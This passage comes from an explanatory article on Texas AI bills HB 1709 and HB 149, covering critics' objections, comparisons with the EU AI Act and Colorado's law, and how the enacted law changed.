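| Biometric identifiers gathered from public images | Systems with the "purpose or capability" of capturing them | Only systems deployed to identify a specific individual |
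| Unlawful sexual images | Systems "capable of" producing them | Unchanged |

In his Hyperdimensional essay on the October draft, Ball pointed out that GPT-4o could infer emotions from a user's face or tone of voice, and that every language model could infer them from text. The ban applied "regardless of the intended use or purpose", so OpenAI could not have defended the model by pointing to its harmless uses. The exception for consent would not have helped much, because if a user pasted in an angry email from her brother, the model could infer his mood without his consent.

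Ball's argument about personal traits is weaker. He imagined sending GPT-4o a recording of himself saying he was a communist, from which it could infer his sex and politics. The draft did not define a biometric identifier, so he relied on a Federal Trade Commission policy statement to argue that a voice recording was one. HB 1709 added a definition that included a "voiceprint", a term that arguably does not cover every recording of someone speaking.

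OpenAI might have been able to argue that the October draft did not apply to its chatbot, because the draft covered only AI systems that could learn "by analyzing how the environment is affected by prior actions". That phrase describes part of how developers train chatbots, but it does not clearly describe what a finished chatbot does when it answers a question. Ball himself noted that on some interpretations the definition covered very few systems. Still, a company could hardly have risked its main product on that argument, and Ball's literal reading of the emotion ban was correct. Roberts later wrote, incorrectly, that HB 1709 also banned some emotion recognition.

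The surviving "capable of" ban covered child sexual abuse images and illegal sexual deepfakes. Few people would object to the aim, but the wording had the same flaw as that of the emotion ban. A general image generator that can draw nudes and realistic faces can probably produce an illegal deepfake if a user gets past its safeguards. Read literally, HB 1709 would have banned the generator even if its developer had worked hard to prevent such deepfakes. Scherer, too, thought this ban raised free-speech concerns.

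### Would liability have led to censorship?

Ball predicted in January that HB 1709 would cause "mass censorship of generative AI", because developers afraid of liability would suppress anything that might offend anyone. He found it comical that the bill also required the new AI council to investigate technology companies' tools for censoring users.

The duty of reasonable care does not support such a broad prediction. The duty concerned unlawful discrimination, and a chatbot's offensive joke does not determine who gets a job or a loan. A developer that sold a model for ranking applicants would have had good reason to change how the model ranked them. The developer might also have made the model blander in general as a precaution, but Ball gave no evidence that this would happen on a large scale.

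He could have made a better case from one of the bans. HB 1709 prohibited AI systems from using traits such as a person's race, religion or economic situation with "the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause harm, so a developer could have broken the rule by accident. The October draft had required "significant harm" and HB 1709 required only "harm", so Capriglione's revision made this standard vaguer. A nervous company might well have blocked advice that mentioned a user's religion or debts.

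The bill also did not define "discriminatory or harmful" content, which a simple chatbot's usage policy had to prohibit for the chatbot to be exempt. The exemption offered almost no benefit, so it gave companies less incentive to censor than it appears to. It did not apply to a chatbot that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and any other chatbot was already outside the high-risk category.

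Another clause barred interpreting the bill to impose any requirement that harmed free speech. A company could have cited it if the attorney general objected to lawful content. But the clause would not have stopped companies from removing such content voluntarily, as Ball expected them to do.

### How powerful was the AI council?

Ball called the proposed Texas Artificial Intelligence Council "the most powerful AI regulator in America". He based this on section 553.102 of the bill, which let the council adopt rules "necessary to administer its duties". The section listed three examples: procedures for requesting advisory opinions, standards for ethical AI development and deployment, and guidelines for evaluating safety, privacy and fairness.

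The council's duties were mostly to advise and train state agencies, study problems such as undue influence by technology companies, and recommend changes in the law. If its rules could only serve those duties, its ethical standards might have guided a state agency's software purchases, but they could not have applied to how a private bank builds a credit model. Ball read the list as granting a separate power, which would have let the council write ethical rules for any company doing business in Texas. The wording allows this reading because it does not limit the standards to state agencies.

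The narrower interpretation fits HB 1709 better than it fits the October draft, which required the council to ensure that AI development in Texas was "safe, ethical, and in the public interest". Thierer complained that the draft defined none of those terms. Under HB 1709, the council would still ensure that AI was ethical, but it would do so by finding gaps in existing law and making recommendations to the legislature. Capriglione also limited the council's advisory opinions to the state's own use of AI, but he left the list of permitted rules unchanged.

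Ball also wrote that the council could help enforce the law, but HB 1709 gave it no power to fine or sue anyone. Besides the attorney general, only state licensing agencies could have imposed penalties, and only on licence holders for banned uses. Without the power to punish anyone, the council would hardly have been the most powerful regulator in America. But a company that disagreed with the council's standards for ethical AI might have had to go to court to find out whether it could ignore them. Capriglione could have prevented that by limiting the standards to state agencies.

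## Was Texas importing European rules, and how did Capriglione answer?

Texas was importing European rules to some extent. HB 1709 repeated several passages of the European Union's AI Act almost word for word, but most of its framework came from Colorado, and it left out the heaviest European requirements. Capriglione answered his critics mainly with a new bill, HB 149, which dropped the rules on high-risk AI but added a ban on political bias that several critics opposed. He seems never to have published a point-by-point reply.

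### The charge

Thierer compared the Texas proposal to European rules in his R Street Institute essay on the October draft. He wrote that the EU requires "prior conformity assessments" for a long list of high-risk uses, so companies must deal with hypothetical problems before they can sell anything. He thought Texas was proposing generally the same model. As a warning, he pointed out that six of the world's seven trillion-dollar companies were American and that Europe had no major AI company in the top 25. Those figures show that Europe is behind, but the EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, too late to have caused the gap, so Thierer would have to blame older European rules.

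In a passage that Meyer quoted, Ball called HB 1709 "a great example of the 'Brussels Effect'", meaning that other countries copy European standards through sheer "institutional momentum". He had already noticed the resemblance in the October draft. Its list of banned uses reminded him of the EU's, and he called its word "deployers" "EU-inflected patois". In February, when a dozen state legislatures were considering such laws, Ball (2025) published *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*. Journalists and lawyers made the comparison too. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* described HB 1709 as modelled on the European act, as Roberts had in Bloomberg Government.

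The coalition letter's 24 signatories did not mention Europe. In the copy on the R Street Institute's site, they compared the October draft to laws in California and Colorado and called it a "restrictive, blue-state model that hampers innovation". The comparison with Colorado is fair, but the one with California is weaker, at least if they meant its best-known AI bill of 2024, which dealt with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

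The critics wanted Texas to copy Utah's "light-touch" law instead. Thierer explained that its main attraction was a "Learning Laboratory" in which companies and state officials agree on relaxed rules for testing new products. He described this as essentially a sandbox. Capriglione's draft also had a sandbox, so the disagreement was over the rest of the draft.

### How European was HB 1709?

The table compares Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* with the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

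| | EU AI Act | HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Banned uses, high-risk systems, disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes, few rules for the rest; separate rules for general-purpose models | Banned uses, high-risk systems, few rules for the rest |
| High-risk systems | Listed uses such as hiring, credit, policing and border control, plus safety components of products such as medical devices | Any system that outweighs every other factor in a consequential decision |
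| Roles | Provider, importer, distributor, deployer | Developer, distributor, deployer |
| Developer's main duty before supplying a high-risk system | Conformity assessment | High-Risk Report for the deployer |
| Who assesses the impact of using it | Mainly public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers | Most deployers, except small businesses |
| Training data | Public summary for general-purpose models, plus technical documentation | Detailed records for generative AI |
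| Highest fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues |

The bill's wording is the critics' best evidence. Article 86 of the EU act lets people affected by certain AI decisions demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". HB 1709 gave Texans a similar right in the same words. Its ban on subliminal manipulation follows Article 5 almost phrase by phrase, and its rule that a bank becomes a developer by putting its own name on a credit model follows Article 25. Colorado's 2024 law contained none of these passages, so Capriglione's drafters probably took them from the European text, directly or through someone's suggestions.

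Some of the Texas bans were broader than the EU's. The EU prohibits social scoring only when the score leads to unfair treatment, for example in an unrelated part of someone's life. HB 1709 prohibited any system intended to give people a social score, whether or not the score harmed them. The October draft's ban on inferring emotions also went further than the EU's, which covers only workplaces and schools.

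The two laws differed more in what they required before a product went on sale. Europe requires a conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk system against detailed legal standards, although the company can do this itself for most of the listed uses. HB 1709 would have required the developer to assess the risks of discrimination and write a report for its customer. Thierer later wrote, in an R Street Institute article on this family of state bills, that "state bureaucrats must determine which AI innovations are allowed to go to market". HB 1709 would not have given any official that power, and the attorney general could not have fined a company over a system it was still testing away from customers.

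Meyer thought the Texas rule on training data went beyond the EU's, because developers would have had to keep "detailed records" and the EU asks only for summaries. HB 1709 may have required more detail, but it required less disclosure, since Texan developers could have kept their records private and European developers must publish their summaries. The R Street Institute's *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers* notes that the EU also requires technical documentation for officials to review.

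Scherer, who wanted a tougher bill, told Meyer that HB 1709 was "not nearly as broad or as burdensome" as the European law. He was mostly right. The EU act covers border control and product safety, has no general exemption for small businesses, and allows far larger fines. But HB 1709 was stricter on some ordinary companies. A large landlord that let an AI system choose its tenants would have had to write an impact assessment every year, while the EU act does not list private renting as a high-risk use.

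### The working group and the Future of Privacy Forum

Ball thought these ideas had reached Texas through a multistate effort. His Hyperdimensional essay on the October draft described the effort as "spearheaded" by the Future of Privacy Forum and claimed that this "well-funded, sophisticated organization" had drafted the core of the bill. His evidence was that four members of the multistate working group's steering committee had introduced strikingly similar bills within a year: Michelle Maldonado in Virginia, Robert Rodriguez in Colorado, James Maroney in Connecticut and Capriglione in Texas. Ball admitted that he could find little about who else had taken part.

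The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) described itself as the group's "neutral convenor". It brought together more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, but the steering committee chose the topics, and only lawmakers and their staff could attend some meetings. The committee was bipartisan, with three Republicans, seven Democrats and an official from California's privacy agency, but that makeup also makes the "blue-state" label understandable.

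On 25 February 2025 the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, responded to what he called inaccurate claims by opponents of state AI laws. He said the Forum did not try to import European-style regulation and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in America. He wrote that the Forum had played no part in the Texas bill and that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Polonetsky also said that over 90 per cent of the Forum's money came from the private sector and that its government grants paid for other work. He then withdrew the Forum from the working group to protect its reputation for neutrality.

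Ball listed Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Forum's members. Their membership makes the Forum an unlikely group to campaign against the technology industry, though it does not show that these companies wanted this bill. Ball suspected that such bills come from people who benefit from the status quo.

The bills clearly share a common source. HB 1709 takes the same main concepts as Colorado's law, and the two have nearly identical exemptions for software that detects departures from past decisions. That obscure exemption also appears in the EU act, so some European wording probably reached Texas through the other states. But the similarities do not prove that the Forum wrote the bills, since legislators often copy one another. The Colorado framework also does not explain the passages on manipulation and explanations, which are the most European parts of HB 1709.

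The Reason Foundation went further than Ball and reported that HB 1709 had "secured backing" from the working group. That is doubtful, because the group warned in an open letter published by IAPP, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, that a model bill by one member "does not imply endorsement by any other member".

### What Capriglione said

Capriglione never hid that he had borrowed ideas. In an email of 28 October 2024, quoted by Pluribus News, he said he had tried to adapt best practices "into a uniquely Texan framework" that would protect both innovation and fundamental rights. His earlier arguments, about reassuring investors and avoiding another long delay like the one over data privacy, are reasons to pass some AI law. They do not show that Texas needed annual impact assessments, since a supporter of Utah's law could have used the same arguments.

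On a panel at the Texas Public Policy Foundation in November, Capriglione said, "It's hard to come up with a bill that everybody likes," because people's red lines sometimes contradict one another. Texas Scorecard, a conservative news site, reported the remark along with his press release of 23 December. In the release he called HB 1709 a "proactive approach" and hoped that other states, and even other countries, would use it as a "blueprint", an outcome the coalition had feared.

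Capriglione did not respond to Meyer's January interview request. In February he sent Pluribus News a short defence of the bill, saying Texans had "valid reasons" to want AI held accountable, including biased algorithms and censorship. He also promised to keep working with interested groups. The statement did not address the European comparison, Ball's seven hiring assessments or the problem with open-source models.

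### What HB 149 changed

Capriglione introduced HB 149 on 14 March. Spencer Ward, director of the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, told Pluribus News that the new bill better reflected what various groups had said over the previous few months. The table compares HB 1709 with HB 149 as introduced (Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*) and as enacted (the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*).

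| | HB 1709 | HB 149 as introduced | HB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it in high-risk systems | Ban on AI intended to discriminate unlawfully | Same ban, with exceptions for insurers and banks |
| Impact assessments | Every year | None | None |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Appeals and explanations | For harmful decisions by high-risk AI | For harmful decisions by any AI | None |
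| Political viewpoints | No specific ban | Ban on intentional discrimination, with extra rules for online platforms | No specific ban |
| Illegal sexual images | Ban on systems "capable of" producing them | Ban on systems built with that "sole intent" | Same |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Usual fine for a fixable violation | $50,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 | $10,000 to $12,000 |

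The changes met many of the objections. Companies no longer had to work out which systems were high-risk, and the new wording on sexual images removed the threat to general image generators. The final law also protects a defendant when someone else misuses its system, which helps open-source developers. It bars the AI council from issuing binding rules.

Press accounts have misdescribed the most important change. Pluribus News reported that "disparate treatment" alone would not prove an intent to discriminate, but the introduced bill and the enacted law both refer to disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, which is normally intentional, so a law that banned intentional discrimination while excusing disparate treatment would make little sense.

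In the earlier example, the employer's screening tool passes 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women. That gap alone does not violate HB 149, but it could support a case if, say, the employer's emails showed that it chose the tool to keep women out. The rejected women also keep their claims under other laws, because the clause applies only to this section of HB 149.

The bank in the car-loan example faces even less legal risk under HB 149, which treats a federally insured bank as complying with the ban on discrimination if it follows all the banking laws.

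The law firm Moore & Van Allen emphasised in *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* that HB 149 has no European-style risk tiers. But Capriglione did bring the bill's social scoring ban closer to the EU act. He limited the ban to government bodies and to scores that lead to unfair treatment, and he narrowed it further by describing that treatment in language taken almost directly from the act.

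### The ban on political bias

As introduced, HB 149 prohibited AI systems that intentionally discriminated against people for their political views. It also barred online platforms from using AI to block, demonetise or "de-boost" users because of their political speech. Czerniawski and NetChoice thought this conflicted with *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about Texas and Florida laws that restricted content moderation. The Supreme Court sent that case back to the lower courts but recognised that platforms exercise protected editorial judgement when they curate what users see.

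The House committee weakened the ban by adding an exception for speech that broke a company's own terms of service, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. Platforms could have avoided much of the ban by rewriting their terms. The text that the House passed in April, *H.B. No. 149* by Capriglione, Button and colleagues, had no such ban. It prohibited only AI built with the "sole intent" of violating someone's rights under the US Constitution. This clause, which is now law, probably means little for private companies, because the Constitution mostly restricts governments. In late May, after both chambers had approved the bill, the Texas Tribune was still reporting that it limited the use of AI to restrict political content.

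### How the critics responded

In March Thierer welcomed the rewrite but told Pluribus News that its content moderation rules raised "some red flags". He thought Capriglione's break with the working group signalled a new direction for Republican states. But when the legislature approved the bill on 30 May, he told the outlet that it was still excessive regulation of "AI commerce and speech" and that Congress should handle these issues. He predicted a court challenge. By then the House had removed the platform rules, and he did not say in his published comment which remaining provisions he thought would fail.

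Czerniawski thanked Capriglione on behalf of Americans for Prosperity for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" and for concentrating on government use of AI. He still asked the committee to reject the bill, mainly because of the political bias ban. He argued that the ban treated political opinion as a protected class, which would expand discrimination law and infringe companies' free speech. He said that if the real worry was officials pressing platforms to remove posts, Texas should restrain those officials.

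NetChoice opposed HB 149 on free-speech grounds too. It also complained that the bill's unclear definition of "intent" would make developers liable for illegal material that users prompted their systems to produce. The committee's version largely fixed that problem by including the protection for companies whose systems other people misuse. Redrafting could not resolve NetChoice's further objection to having another state law while the Trump administration was developing a national policy.

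Even so, Czerniawski was the only person who testified against the bill at the hearing on 26 March, according to the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025). The Texas Association of Business and TechNet, a technology trade group, testified without taking a side. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation spoke in favour, and later told The Texas Tribune that the bill gave companies "clear rules of the road and protection against a litigious hellscape".

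Some supporters of regulation regretted what Texas had given up. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, called HB 149 "a far more minimalist approach" in Pluribus News. Kevin Welch, the president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill's focus on real harms but told the Tribune that citizens needed the right to sue. But Capriglione called HB 149 the country's "most robust, outcomes-based AI regulatory framework" in a tweet after the House's final vote, quoted by Pluribus News.

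### Since the law took effect

HB 149 has been in force since January 2026, but Attorney General Ken Paxton can demand information under it only after a complaint through a special web page, which he had until 1 September to create. The law's first year therefore offers only limited evidence of how it works. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes Paxton as an aggressive enforcer against AI companies, but under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws. These include Capriglione's privacy law, which Paxton used in December 2024 to investigate Character.AI and other companies over children's privacy.

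The court challenge that Thierer predicted would be harder to win now than in March 2025, because the platform rules are gone. The Chambers guide still considers the law's future uncertain, because the Trump administration wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Governor Abbott anticipated this problem in the signing statement that accompanies the Texas Legislature's final text. He told state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law ever stopped Texas from enforcing its AI rules.
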